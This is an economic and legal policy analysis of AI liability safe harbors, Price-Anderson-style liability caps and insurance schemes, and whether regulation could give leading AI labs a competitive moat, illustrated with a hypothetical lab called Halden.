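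In May, OpenAI disowned the bill's main provision. "We do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444," Niedermeyer wrote in testimony to the Illinois Senate, which Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* quotes. She said some people had mistaken OpenAI's silence about the safe harbor for an endorsement. OpenAI had supported the bill, she wrote, because it contributed to a coordinated approach and a path toward national standards.

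This explanation is only partly convincing. S.B. 3444 made publishing a protocol a condition of immunity, not a requirement, so without the safe harbor the bill would have required almost nothing. According to Transformer, Cunningham had also described the bill as "an initiative of OpenAI", so it is hard to believe that the company had no view on its central provision.

The part about national standards is easier to believe. In August 2025, Lehane asked California's governor, on OpenAI's behalf, to accept compliance with federal and international frameworks in place of state law (*Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, 2025). S.B. 3444 offered something close to that. A developer with a suitable protocol could qualify by agreeing to follow the EU's code or by letting a federal agency test its models. OpenAI may have wanted this and also welcomed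 the immunity.

OpenAI gave up little when it withdrew its support for the safe harbor, because the sponsor had already predicted that it would not survive. The bill went back to the Senate's Assignments committee on 22 May without a floor vote, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). A week later the legislature passed S.B. 315, the audit law described earlier, as McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* (2026) reports. S.B. 315 grew out of the rival bill, and OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed it by the time it passed.

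### What can a safe harbor improve?

Few people defended the Illinois version, but there are better arguments for a demanding safe harbor. Ball argues mainly that it would provide certainty. If lawsuits govern AI, judges and juries without technical expertise will write the first real standards, in whatever order cases arrive. He thinks one bad ruling could delay American developers by much more than a month while they compete with China. He also points to the 1980s, when unpredictable liability left makers of vaccines, aircraft and sports equipment unable to afford insurance, or sometimes to get it at all.

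Ball compares AI to electricity and the telephone. If a fraudster calls thousands of people, the victims can't sue the phone company. He argues that people can misuse intelligence in many more ways than a railroad, so a court could call almost any misuse foreseeable. But a lab can train its model to refuse some dangerous requests, while a phone company can't easily stop a fraudulent call in progress. Ball acknowledges that many of the industries with this protection are among the most heavily regulated in the country. The comparison therefore supports immunity for labs that accept strict oversight, and his plan provides that oversight only if the private bodies are strict.

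A safe harbor can also push labs beyond common practice, which Weil thinks negligence law fails to do. Suppose a safeguard that no other lab uses costs $10 million and prevents $15 million in expected harm. A certifier can require it, and Halden will then buy it as long as the immunity is worth more than the combined cost of the safeguard and the audit.

Under Ball's plan, the commission could also revoke the licence of a private body it found negligent, and every lab that body had certified would lose its immunity. Suppose Halden's immunity is worth $100 million, and a lenient body would save it $5 million a year. If there is a 10% chance each year that the body loses its licence over another client's accident, Halden's expected loss is $10 million a year, and it should choose a stricter body. If the chance is only 2%, the expected loss is $2 million, and Halden should join the lenient one.

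The threat to revoke a lenient body's licence therefore works only if the government will carry it out. If three of the five leading labs had joined the same body, revoking its licence would expose most of the industry to lawsuits, and officials might hesitate. Hadfield and Clark suggest that governments could limit each body's share of the market, which would make revocation less disruptive. Even after revocation, if labs lose their immunity only for later accidents, the victims of the accident that exposed the lenient body still can't sue.

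### Lenient certifiers, old standards and unpaid victims

Hadfield and Clark admit that private regulators may help their customers cheat, and they cite two failures in other industries. Credit rating agencies failed before the 2008 financial crisis, when the law shielded them from liability for mistaken ratings and no government body formally supervised them. The Federal Aviation Administration's underfunded oversight failed to prevent the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX.

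Hadfield replies that a regulator's market share falls to zero if it loses its licence, and that rival regulators have a reason to expose it. She thinks private regulators would probably be no easier to capture than public ones. This is plausible when the government can measure results, for example by comparing how often the self-driving cars under each regulator crash. But officials can't count the biological attacks that a good regulator prevented. For that danger, Hadfield and Clark would have a group of experts judge whether a regulator's tests justify "high confidence" that a model is safe. With few results to go on, the experts would have to assess the regulator's methods, much as a licensing agency assesses a lab's.

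Frontier AI may also have too few developers to support competing regulators. Hadfield and Clark warn that a market with only two or three developers could hardly sustain several regulators. If each regulator needed three clients to survive, five leading labs could support only one.

Standards can go out of date between audits. Suppose Halden passes its audit in January, and in May researchers publish a new way around its safeguards that would cost $5 million to fix. Without a safe harbor, a court could ask what a careful lab would have done in May. The safe harbor may leave Halden with no financial reason to act before the next January, unless ignoring the problem would count as gross negligence or the certifier changes its standard sooner. Private certifiers can probably revise a standard faster than a legislature can, but they have to persuade the labs that pay them to accept the cost.

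Under Ball's plan, a certified lab that was merely negligent would owe victims nothing. If criminals used Halden's model in an attack that injured 300 people, at $2 million each, the damage would be $600 million, and the criminals probably couldn't pay it. Ball points out that victims receive only about half of what defendants pay in the tort system, compared with an estimated 85% under the federal program for vaccine injuries. But his plan includes no similar fund for people whose claims it would block. According to PPC Land, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI suggested to Politico that states should instead require AI companies to carry insurance. That would pay some victims and give insurers a reason to study the risks.

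### When does immunity become a competitive asset?

Immunity is worth most to the companies with the most assets. Suppose a lab with $100 billion and a company with $1 billion each have a model with a 0.2% chance of causing a $10 billion accident for which a court would hold them liable. The lab's expected liability is $20 million, while the company's is $2 million because it can't pay more than it has. If a certificate that grants immunity costs $10 million, only the lab will buy it.

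The certificate leaves the lab $10 million better off, but the lab still pays $8 million more than its smaller competitor. On these figures, immunity mostly removes a disadvantage that liability had created for the lab. It protects the lab more if uncertified companies end up worse off than before. For example, if large customers insist on certified suppliers, the smaller company must either pay $10 million for protection worth $2 million to it or lose those sales.

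Lawsuits could also move to companies without certificates. Suppose a start-up builds a chemistry assistant on Halden's certified model, and a criminal misuses it. The victims can't sue Halden, so they sue the start-up for the full amount. The start-up gets the same protection only if it can afford a certificate and a private body will issue one.

Ball expects private bodies to specialise, with some serving start-ups and others serving developers of open models. A body for open developers could help them a great deal. Ball argues that negligence would amount to strict liability for them, because a court could always find that a closed model would have had stronger safeguards. But open developers often can't monitor how people use their models. If every private body required monitoring, those developers couldn't qualify, and the immunity would protect their closed competitors.

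S.B. 3444 would have made small developers ineligible for the immunity, whereas coverage thresholds usually exempt small companies from a burden. A company that spent $80 million on computing and stayed under 10²⁶ operations could not have obtained the immunity, however safe its model was.

Legislators could limit the advantage by subsidising certificates for small developers. They could also use a weaker version that Ball describes, in which courts would presume that a certified lab took reasonable care, but a victim who proved it was careless would still win.

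## What do liability caps and government indemnity in nuclear power show?

A liability cap limits how much a company has to pay for one accident, even if the company was careless. With indemnification, the government promises to pay claims that would otherwise fall on the company. Congress gave the nuclear power industry both in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, and several writers now propose similar laws for AI. The Act probably helped the industry get started. It did little to protect one reactor operator from another, and its effect on safety is hard to separate from the effect of regulation.

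### Who pays after a nuclear accident?

Private insurance pays first. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, says in its *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* that the owner of each nuclear site must carry $500 million of cover for harm to the public. In 2025, the average premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million.

If the damage exceeds $500 million, every operator in the country must contribute, up to about $158 million per reactor. With 95 reactors taking part, this pool could supply about $15 billion. If a court finds that claims may exceed that, operators owe up to 5% more, or about $7.9 million per reactor. The total comes to a little over $16 billion, and operators owe nothing beyond it. Congress is then committed to decide whether victims need further relief, but it has not promised a particular sum.

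An accident that did $10 billion of damage would cost the insurers $500 million and the operators $100 million per reactor. The company whose reactor failed would pay the same rate per reactor as the others. If the damage were $50 billion, about $34 billion would fall to Congress or the victims.

The pool holds no money until an accident happens. Earth Track, a critic of energy subsidies, points out that operators would pay their shares over roughly six years and that the pool shrinks as reactors close. It also says the lowest official estimate of the cost of the Fukushima cleanup in Japan is more than 15 times what the American system could supply.

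In return for the cap, operators gave up some of their defences. After a serious release of radiation, they are strictly liable, as Dubin and Rothwell explain in *Preparing for the Improbable* (1987).

### What the industry wanted in the 1950s

Utilities largely refused to build reactors without affordable insurance, and insurers would not sell it to them. A reactor accident was very unlikely, but it could cost more than everything a utility owned. Companies that built reactors or supplied parts had a similar worry, because one lawsuit could cost them far more than they had earned from the sale. The Act relieved these companies, as well as the utilities, of any liability to the public above the cap.

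*The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a report to Congress by the NRC's contractors, says the law was meant to make sure that money would be available for victims and to remove a barrier to private investment. In the early years, the government promised to cover damages beyond the private insurance and charged operators a fee for this. For large reactors, the operators' pool has since replaced that promise.

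Congress expected the industry to need this help for about ten years, but it has renewed the Act repeatedly. The latest renewal, in 2024, extended the Act to the end of 2065.

Investors still make the same demand. In July 2026 a $40 billion plan for Japan to finance small reactors in Tennessee and Alabama stalled because Japanese lenders feared they might be liable for a meltdown. American officials had assured them they would not be, but had not put that assurance in legal form, according to nuclear-news' *US and Japan clash over meltdown liability in $40bn nuclear power deal* (2026), a repost of a *Financial Times* report.

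### How large is the subsidy?

The cap saves operators the cost of insuring against damage above it. To estimate the saving, economists multiply the probability of each very large accident by the damage above the cap and add the results. The estimate depends heavily on the probabilities. A $16 billion cap saves the operator $84,000 a year if a $100 billion accident has a one-in-a-million chance of happening each year, and $8.4 million if the chance is one in ten thousand.

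Large nuclear accidents are too rare for anyone to measure their probability directly. Dubin and Rothwell (1990), in *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, estimated the probability of every size of loss by fitting a curve to what insurers charged for the first $160 million of cover and the NRC's estimate of the chance of a worst-case accident. They put the subsidy at $60 million per reactor per year before 1982, when the cap was $560 million, and at $22 million under the $7 billion cap that Congress set in 1988.

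Heyes and Liston-Heyes (1998) found that Dubin and Rothwell had misread the insurance contracts and overstated the subsidy by a factor of four to ten. Correcting the error would reduce their $22 million estimate to between $2.2 million and $5.5 million.

In 2008 the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated the subsidy using engineers' studies instead of insurance premiums. It took accident probabilities from an NRC study of a plant in Virginia and the pattern of injuries and property damage from a study of one near Philadelphia, and it valued each death at $5 million. The CBO's *Results and Implications of the Analysis* puts the subsidy at about $600,000 per reactor per year. The accident it describes, which would cause $500 billion of damage and happen three times in 100 million years, would account for only $15,000 of that, so the published inputs don't explain the estimate. The CBO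 warned against treating the figure as precise.

| Estimate | Yearly subsidy per reactor | Main source of the probabilities | Cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dubin and Rothwell | $60 million, then $22 million | Insurance premiums and an NRC worst case | $560 million, then $7 billion |
| Heyes and Liston-Heyes | $2.2 million to $5.5 million, applied to the later figure | The same method, with the contracts reread | $7 billion |
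| Congressional Budget Office | $600,000 | Engineers' risk studies | About $10 billion |

The estimates use dollars from different years, but inflation explains little of the gap. For 95 reactors, the subsidy would total $57 million a year at the lowest estimate and about $2.1 billion a year at $22 million per reactor.

Much of the difference comes from insurers' greater pessimism. In 1987 Dubin and Rothwell calculated that premiums implied a probability of a serious accident at least thirty times the NRC's. Insurers may have been closer to the truth. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) reports a 1981 study in which premiums implied serious core damage about once in 400 years of reactor operation, while a government-commissioned report put it at once in 20,000. A 1992 review of actual events found the insurers' figure more accurate. But core damage doesn't always cause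 great harm outside the plant. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, roughly half of the private cover then available.

Anthony Heyes later called both academic estimates, including his own, "at best, unreliable and, at worst, deeply flawed" in *Regulation* (2002), because both assume that someone at an insurance company knows the true odds. He did not think his own lower figure was more accurate than the one it corrected.

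The Act's liability cap is a subsidy compared with a law that made every operator insure in full. Some people deny that there is any subsidy, since the government has never had to pay for an accident above the cap. Heyes replies that if the government paid his car insurance, he would be better off whether or not he crashed. A better objection is that operators would not insure in full without the Act either. Atomic Insights, a pro-nuclear blog, quotes a later article in which Rothwell found "no direct subsidy", arguing that a company without a cap would buy what insurance it could and go bankrupt in a larger accident. A utility with $3 billion in assets could never have paid a $50 billion claim. The Act therefore gives such a company much less than the estimates imply, and it gives victims access to other operators' money.

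### Did the Act make reactors safer?

The cap reduces an operator's reason to prevent the worst accidents. Heyes thought a worst case could cost $100 billion, far more than the operator would lose. But an operator still has a lot to lose, because an accident can destroy its plant. Cleaning up the damaged reactor at Three Mile Island was expected to cost $1 billion, about 14 times what the insurers paid in claims and legal costs.

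Sharing the cost of an accident equally also weakens each operator's incentive to prevent one. In the $10 billion accident described above, a company with one reactor pays about 1% of the damage it caused. Dubin and Rothwell modelled how soon a utility would install safety equipment that the NRC had ordered without setting a deadline. An average plant waited 3.8 years when each reactor owed at most $5 million after an accident. Raising the maximum to $65 million shortened the wait only to 3.6 years. When plants that had installed the equipment also owed 30% less, the wait fell to about 1.7 years. These figures come from a model, not from observed behavior, but they suggest that charging safer plants less matters more than raising the charge for everyone.

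Private insurers charge safer plants less. American Nuclear Insurers, the association that sells the first $500 million of cover, employs nuclear engineers who inspect each site. In 1987 a plant's safety record could lower its premium by up to 20% or raise it by up to 30%. At the average premium of $800,000, the difference between the best and worst plants was $400,000 a year, a small sum for a utility.

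The stronger argument for shared liability is that it gives operators a reason to watch one another. The industry has its own inspectorate, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) describes a case in which a utility ignored INPO's warnings. INPO took the warnings to the utility's board and the NRC, and two of the utility's top executives lost their jobs.

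But shared bills were only one reason for this vigilance. The industry founded INPO after Three Mile Island, more than twenty years after the Act. Operators knew another accident could turn the public against all of them, and they feared stricter rules. The NRC also inspected them throughout. Since no American accident has drawn on the operators' pool, there is no direct evidence of how much the threat of a $158 million bill improves safety.

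### Did it keep competitors out?

The Price-Anderson Act made it easier for companies to enter the nuclear power industry. Every licensed operator gets the same liability cap, including a company building its first reactor, so established operators gain no advantage over new ones. Owners of coal and gas plants have no such cap, which gives nuclear power an advantage over them.

Licensing has the opposite effect. The CBO estimated that designing and licensing the first plant of a new type costs $300 million to $500 million, compared with roughly $100 million for later ones. If the first plant bore that whole difference, its electricity would cost about 15% more. Full accident insurance would probably add no more than 1%. Some of the first plant's expense is for design, and companies could share it, but these figures suggest that licensing and construction costs are the first place to look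 for what discouraged new reactor companies.

One part of the Act may favor large plants. Operators of all reactors of 100 megawatts or more share the damages equally, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). The operator of a 100-megawatt reactor can therefore owe as much as the operator of one ten times as powerful.

### Vaccines and rockets

Congress protected vaccine makers and launch companies in different ways. The National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986 sends most injury claims to a special federal program before any lawsuit. A tax on each dose finances the program, and victims don't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. Under a 1988 law, a launch company buys insurance of up to $500 million against harm to the public, and the government may pay claims beyond that insurance, up to a higher limit.

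| | First payer | Next payer | Claims above that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | The site's insurer | All reactor operators | Congress decides |
| Childhood vaccines | A fund financed by a tax on doses | The manufacturer, in the limited cases where a victim can still sue | No separate layer |
| Commercial launches | The launch company's insurer | The government, if Congress provides the money | The launch company |

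The vaccine tax a manufacturer owes rises with its sales, so a new manufacturer pays little at first. But the tax rate is the same for safer and riskier vaccines. Launch companies remain liable for the largest accidents, which gives a rich company some reason to prevent them, but a poor company has less reason because it would go bankrupt before paying all the damages.

Companies in all three industries also need government approval before they can operate or sell, so regulators can require the precautions that this protection gives them less reason to take. A liability cap for AI developers would lack that safeguard unless Congress also required approval.

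### Proposals to copy the Act for AI

The Trump administration prefers to rely on existing liability law. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks argue this would work better than new rules. But it also reports that few precedents define who pays when an AI agent causes damage, which makes the risk harder to insure. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) argues that the government should help build an AI insurance market, for much the same reason that Congress intervened in 1957.

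Cristian Trout has worked out the most detailed proposals. In 2024 he recommended three rules for AI accidents that cause, or easily could have caused, catastrophic losses:

- The developer would be strictly liable.
- Victims could sue only the developer.
- The law would cap the developer's liability and require it to carry insurance.

If someone misused a chemistry assistant that a start-up had built on Halden's model, the victims would have to sue Halden. The start-up would be safe from a ruinous lawsuit but would have less reason to screen its customers. Trout would accept that weaker incentive because he thinks developers can usually prevent such accidents most cheaply.

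He argues that the cap would reduce safety only slightly if Congress set it high enough, since bankruptcy already limits what a company can pay. He doubts that a cap much above $200 billion would make developers any more careful. But in the earlier example of a $10 billion accident, a low cap of $5 billion would halve what a rich lab gains from the $50 million precaution, from $80 million to $40 million, so the lab would no longer take it.

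Trout's 2025 paper proposes requiring only the few leading developers to buy insurance, for at least about $2 billion each, against specified catastrophes such as biological attacks and failures of critical infrastructure. They could not use a subsidiary that insures only its parent, because it would probably do what the parent wanted. If ordinary insurers refused to sell such large policies, the labs could form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. If they did not, the government would force insurance companies to form a pool. Trout now works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance business, but it did not fund the paper.

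Insurers told Trout that a policy covering a lab for up to a few hundred million dollars might cost 6 to 10% of the insured amount each year, or $18 million to $30 million for $300 million of cover. A reactor owner pays about 0.2%.

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes compulsory government indemnity for losses too large to insure. Developers would pay a risk-based fee for each large training run. The nuclear program once set its fees by multiplying a plant's power output by a fixed number, so an operator couldn't lower them by taking more care. Trout would instead survey experts on the chance of each disaster. If they put a 0.01% chance on a $1 trillion disaster, a fee equal to the expected harm would be $100 million, rising to $1 billion if they put the chance at 0.1%.

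The survey would pay experts more for answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. In theory, this rewards honesty as long as most of the other respondents are honest. Developers would answer too. Because they have a reason to understate the danger, Trout suggests ignoring a developer's answers when setting its own fee. He concedes that the method needs more testing.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) also proposes a layered scheme, closer to the nuclear one, in which the government pays only for losses above what private insurers and the industry cover. In exchange, the government could demand security measures, transparency or premiums. Price-Anderson has earned the government modest net revenue so far, but one very large accident could reverse that.

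### Would it work with five labs?

A pool needs many members to raise a large sum while keeping each member's share affordable. If five labs each owed $158 million after an accident, they could raise only $790 million. To match the nuclear pool's $15 billion, they would owe $3 billion each, which the richest labs could pay but a lab with $1 billion in assets could not. Dividing the bill by revenue would solve this, but the pool would then depend on two or three companies.

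The members might also suffer losses at the same time. Copies of one AI model share the same weaknesses, and an attack that works on one lab's model may work on others, whereas a meltdown in Ohio doesn't make a reactor in Texas fail the same day. Insurers want many separate risks, so that premiums from customers who had no accident can cover the losses of those who did.

Insurers also have few past losses from AI to base a price on. They had little more to go on for reactors in 1957, yet their later estimates proved better than the government's. But a reactor design may stay in use for decades, while labs replace their models every few months. Trout finds that insurers cope fairly well with dangers they have thought about but badly with those they haven't. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, they commonly included terrorism in business policies at no extra charge, then lost $32.5 billion.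 He rightly replies that governments and markets didn't foresee the attacks either, but that doesn't make the premiums more reliable.

Total damage is also harder to establish for AI. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) warns of disputes over which "AI incidents" the scheme should cover. A $16 billion scheme would cover only 1.6% of a $1 trillion catastrophe. Even nuclear insurers offer little more cover, after inflation, than they did in 1957.

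For competition, the insurance requirement matters more than the cap. Like immunity, a cap mainly helps rich labs, and it does nothing for a company whose assets are worth less than the cap. Compulsory insurance adds a cost for less wealthy labs. A $30 million premium would be 6% of revenue for a lab with $500 million in sales. Trout suggests that smaller developers could buy less insurance, if the law covered them at all.

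Trout's preferred insurer could also give the leading labs power over new competitors. Nuclear utilities mostly served their own regions when they began inspecting one another, so a bad report seldom won the inspector's employer any customers. AI labs, however, compete for the same customers. If the leading labs owned the only insurer, a new lab would have to show them its safety work and buy legally required insurance at a price they set. Trout would allow the government to regulate premiums, which would help, but the new lab would also need a right to appeal if the insurer refused to cover it.

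## Could regulation give AI companies a moat that their technology does not?

Some critics think AI labs ask for regulation because nothing else protects them from competitors for long. Their argument has three premises:

1. Competitors soon match whatever a leading lab releases.
2. AI rules are expensive for those competitors to follow.
3. The rules apply to those competitors.

If all three hold, regulation could give the labs a moat that their technology doesn't. In late 2026 their technical leads are indeed short, though the labs have other advantages. But the laws in force cost little to follow and don't cover many of the most important competitors.

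### How long does a technical lead last?

The phrase "no moat" comes from a memo that Luke Sernau, a senior Google engineer, circulated inside the company in early April 2023. According to Fortune (2023), he argued that Google was losing its edge to open models such as Meta's recently leaked LLaMA, not to OpenAI. The memo also leaked, and Patel and Ahmad (2023) published it in May as *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, with a warning that it was one employee's opinion and that they disagreed with it.

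They had good reason to disagree at the time. Their research firm, SemiAnalysis, later averaged scores from four benchmarks and got 75.7 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and 39.9 for Meta's open Llama-2-70B. Open models did not close that gap until July 2024.

The gap is now much smaller. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures it by taking the score of an open-weight model, which anyone can download, and finding the first day a publicly available closed model reached that score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese lab Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177. Kimi was 64 days behind when Moonshot released it a month earlier, and the lag will keep growing until somebody releases a better open model.

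Other measurements show a longer lead for the closed labs. Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months across many skills, but Barry finds a lag of six to seven months in hacking ability (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). *How far behind are open models?* reports a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones, perhaps because developers tune their models to tests they can see. Raschka notes that the labs may also have had stronger models in private before they released them. Together, these findings suggest that a competitor can download a model as good as today's best within a year, and often within a few months.

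Prices also fall quickly. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year. The cost falls by 66% a quarter at first, slowing to 32% a quarter two years later. One explanation they offer is that a company can briefly charge extra for a new ability, until competition and better technology bring the price down. If Halden charged $10 for a task that no other model could do, a 66% fall would bring the price to $3.40 three months later.

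This doesn't mean that cheap imitators are taking the labs' customers, since Roodman and Bye's main example compares two OpenAI models. In January 2025, o3 scored 75% on a test of PhD-level science at about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question. In *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, Tabarrok (2026) concludes that open models threaten the labs less than they seem to, because the labs are cutting their own costs too.

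Customers' bills may not be falling. Zhu (2026) estimates in *The Price of Intelligence* that quality-adjusted prices fell by about half each year in 2025 and 2026, far more slowly than 13-fold. The price of completing a task stopped falling because newer models process much more text to do it.

### What competitors can't download

A company that downloads Kimi gets a model, but not the means to build the next one. At the end of 2025, OpenAI was using computing power equal to about 1.7 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). SpaceXAI, which used the least of the five leading labs compared, was using the equivalent of about 615,000. OpenAI has committed to spending around $50 billion on computing in 2026. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million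 in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

The labs also have customers and the data those customers produce. OpenAI serves about a billion people. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), from the newsletter Interconnects, suggests that closed labs could pull ahead of open models by training their own directly on users' feedback. A start-up with few users could download an open model but would lack the feedback needed to train it this way.

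These advantages matter less for routine work. In Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), one investor predicts that open models will eventually handle 95% of companies' queries. In the same article, Raffi Krikorian of Mozilla, which promotes open-source software, says cheaper models can do many routine tasks for as little as a fiftieth of the cost. But the remaining work may be the most profitable. According to Interconnects, the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, which leaves open models in "perpetual catch-up".

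So a leading lab cannot keep any particular ability to itself for long, but it has a large advantage in producing new ones. That advantage lasts only while the lab can pay to develop them. A lab that expects to run short of money therefore has more reason to want legal protection than one that can raise another $50 billion.

### What does compliance cost?

Estimates have come from both sides. The Future Society, a nonprofit that wanted stricter rules, published *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023). Rinehart's *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (2025) opposed an early version of the RAISE Act that still required regular outside audits. *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act* cites a third estimate, from Germany's Federal Statistical Office.

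| Rule | Source of estimate | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Draft EU AI Act, model trained with 10²⁴ operations | The Future Society | €820,000 per model |
| Draft EU AI Act, model trained with 10²⁶ operations | The Future Society | €1.4 million per model |
| EU AI Act, "high-risk" system | German statistical office | About $600,000 to start, then $100,000 a year |
| Early RAISE Act, with audits | Rinehart | 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year, then 280 to 1,600 a year |

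The Future Society estimated the cost of complying with the European Parliament's draft, the strictest text then under negotiation. It assumed that the smaller model would need five extra staff for three months at San Francisco salaries, an outside evaluation and new paperwork. It put the total investment behind a 10²⁶ FLOP model at €2 billion, so compliance would add 0.07%, compared with 1.34% for the smaller model. These percentages somewhat understate the burden, because the investment includes chips that the developer can reuse. But even if the larger model cost only €100 million to train, compliance would add 1.4%.

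Rinehart got his figures by asking leading language models to read the bill and estimate how many hours compliance would take. At $200 an hour, his highest figure comes to $562,000 in the first year, or 0.14% of the $400 million that Halden spent on training. An article on AI legislation from AEI, the think tank that published Rinehart's piece, calls compliance estimates "notoriously unreliable", and using language models doesn't solve that problem. But Rinehart is a critic of the bill, so he had no reason to choose a method that would understate its cost.

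Nobody seems to have published an estimate of what S.B. 53 costs developers. The California Legislature's fiscal analysis covers costs to the state, such as enforcing the whistleblower rules. The California State Assembly analysis records that a plan for independent audits from 2030 was dropped from the bill, so the law probably costs developers less than the early RAISE Act would have.

There don't seem to be published estimates for the Illinois, Massachusetts or federal audit measures either. The earlier example assumed a lab would pay $20 million a year under the Massachusetts version. Anthropic spent that much on computing and infrastructure about every four and a half hours in the third quarter of 2026.

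Industry groups describe the burden as heavier. The trade association CCIA called the EU's Code of Practice a "disproportionate burden" on AI companies, according to IPWatchdog's *EU Publishes Code of Practice as Deadline for AI Act's Provisions* (2025). CCIA could be right if the main expense is not staff time. None of these estimates includes the sales a company loses when a rule delays its model. In the earlier example, two more weeks of testing cost Halden about $190 million, more than 300 times Rinehart's highest figure.

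Delay is also the burden that most hurts a company trying to catch up. If Moonshot had to wait an extra 30 days to release a model that was 64 days behind, the model would be 94 days behind when it came out.

### How many companies do the rules cover?

The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations covers roughly a dozen developers. Epoch AI's list of models above that level, which runs to about mid-2025, names 33 models from twelve developers. Seven are American, three are Chinese (ByteDance, Huawei and Z.ai), and the other two are Mistral in France and Aramco in Saudi Arabia. The number of models is uncertain, because Epoch AI had no compute figure for eight of them and CSIS later counted only about 18. But a dozen developers fits what the Code's drafters expected. According to the think tank interface, they thought its safety chapter would apply to between five and 15 companies at a time.

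That number has grown quickly. In December 2023 The Future Society counted only two developers that had trained models with more than 10²⁵ operations, OpenAI and Inflection, and it wasn't certain about Inflection. Epoch AI warns that regulators will have to either cope with a large number of models or raise such thresholds over time.

Far fewer companies meet the American test of 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue. Epoch AI lists figures above 10²⁶ for only two models, xAI's Grok-3 and, more speculatively, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. All five leading labs have probably crossed that threshold by now, although they don't publish the figures that would confirm this. The threshold is only about five times the computing used to train GPT-4, and Epoch AI estimates that a lab with a million H100s could do dozens of GPT-4-sized training runs at once. S.B. 53 also counts the computing that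 a developer later uses to fine-tune or modify a model toward the threshold, as Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) explains.

The next companies to face the full duties of S.B. 53 will probably be large ones. The law counts the revenue of a developer's affiliates, so Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia would be covered once they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. ByteDance and Huawei also have sales far above the $500 million threshold. Mistral and Z.ai would have to reach both thresholds on their own. An earlier version of the bill set the revenue threshold at $100 million. Legislators raised it in response to opponents, which spared some of the smaller companies that the law would have to hold back to give the largest labs a moat.

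A challenger can also come close to the frontier without using enough computing to qualify. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind the best closed model when it came out in January 2025, by Raschka's measure, but no DeepSeek model appears on Epoch AI's list. An early version of the RAISE Act tried to address one version of this problem by covering smaller models distilled from large ones, meaning trained to imitate their answers, but the bill applied only to developers that had spent at least $100 million on computing.

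### Can a regulator reach a foreign model that people download?

On paper, regulation could give AI companies a moat. The EU's rules apply to any developer that puts a model on the European market, wherever the developer is based, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). S.B. 53's definitions don't exclude foreign companies either, and making a model available for others to copy counts as deploying it.

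In practice, enforcement depends on what the developer has to lose in Europe. If Moonshot sells access to Kimi there, the AI Office can threaten those sales. If Moonshot only publishes the model and has no European assets, the office can announce a fine but may never collect it. Companies that have already downloaded the model can keep using it.

A regulator could instead target the businesses that offer the model, such as cloud companies. But CSIS notes that S.B. 53 and the RAISE Act place duties only on developers, whereas the vetoed S.B. 1047 also covered companies that supply computing power. California therefore can't use S.B. 53 to make an American cloud company stop offering Kimi.

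Congress or the administration could go further and ban such models. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. Large businesses would probably obey a ban, since they have lawyers to advise them and reputations to protect. Individuals would be much harder to stop, because they can run open models at home. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best open models able to run on a home computer's graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier.

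The main weakness in the no-moat argument as applied to current law is that the competitors doing most to shorten the labs' technical lead, Chinese developers of downloadable models, are also the hardest to regulate. An American rule that Amazon obeys and Moonshot ignores would protect the leading labs from Amazon's model, which is six months behind theirs, but not from Moonshot's, which is three months behind.

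### Which rules could work as a moat?

| Rule | Main cost to a challenger | Could it work as a moat? |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure above $500 million in revenue | Staff time | No |
| Audits above a spending threshold | Fees, and perhaps a wait for an auditor | Only against well-funded American start-ups, and only if the wait delays release |
| EU duties above a fixed 10²⁵ operations | Staff time and legal risk | Weakly, but more as training runs grow |
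| Licensing that binds only developers within reach | Months of delay | Yes against domestic challengers, but not against foreign downloads |
| Licensing or a ban that also binds cloud companies and business users | Loss of most of the market | Yes |

Licensing delays could protect the leading lab much more than the cost of paperwork does, because its technical lead is so short. Suppose Halden is three months ahead of a challenger and both need a licence. If each review takes four months, Halden is still three months ahead. If the challenger's review takes seven months because the agency doesn't know the company, Halden's lead doubles to six months, and it can charge its higher price for longer. Compliance costs, by every published estimate, are far too small to have that effect.

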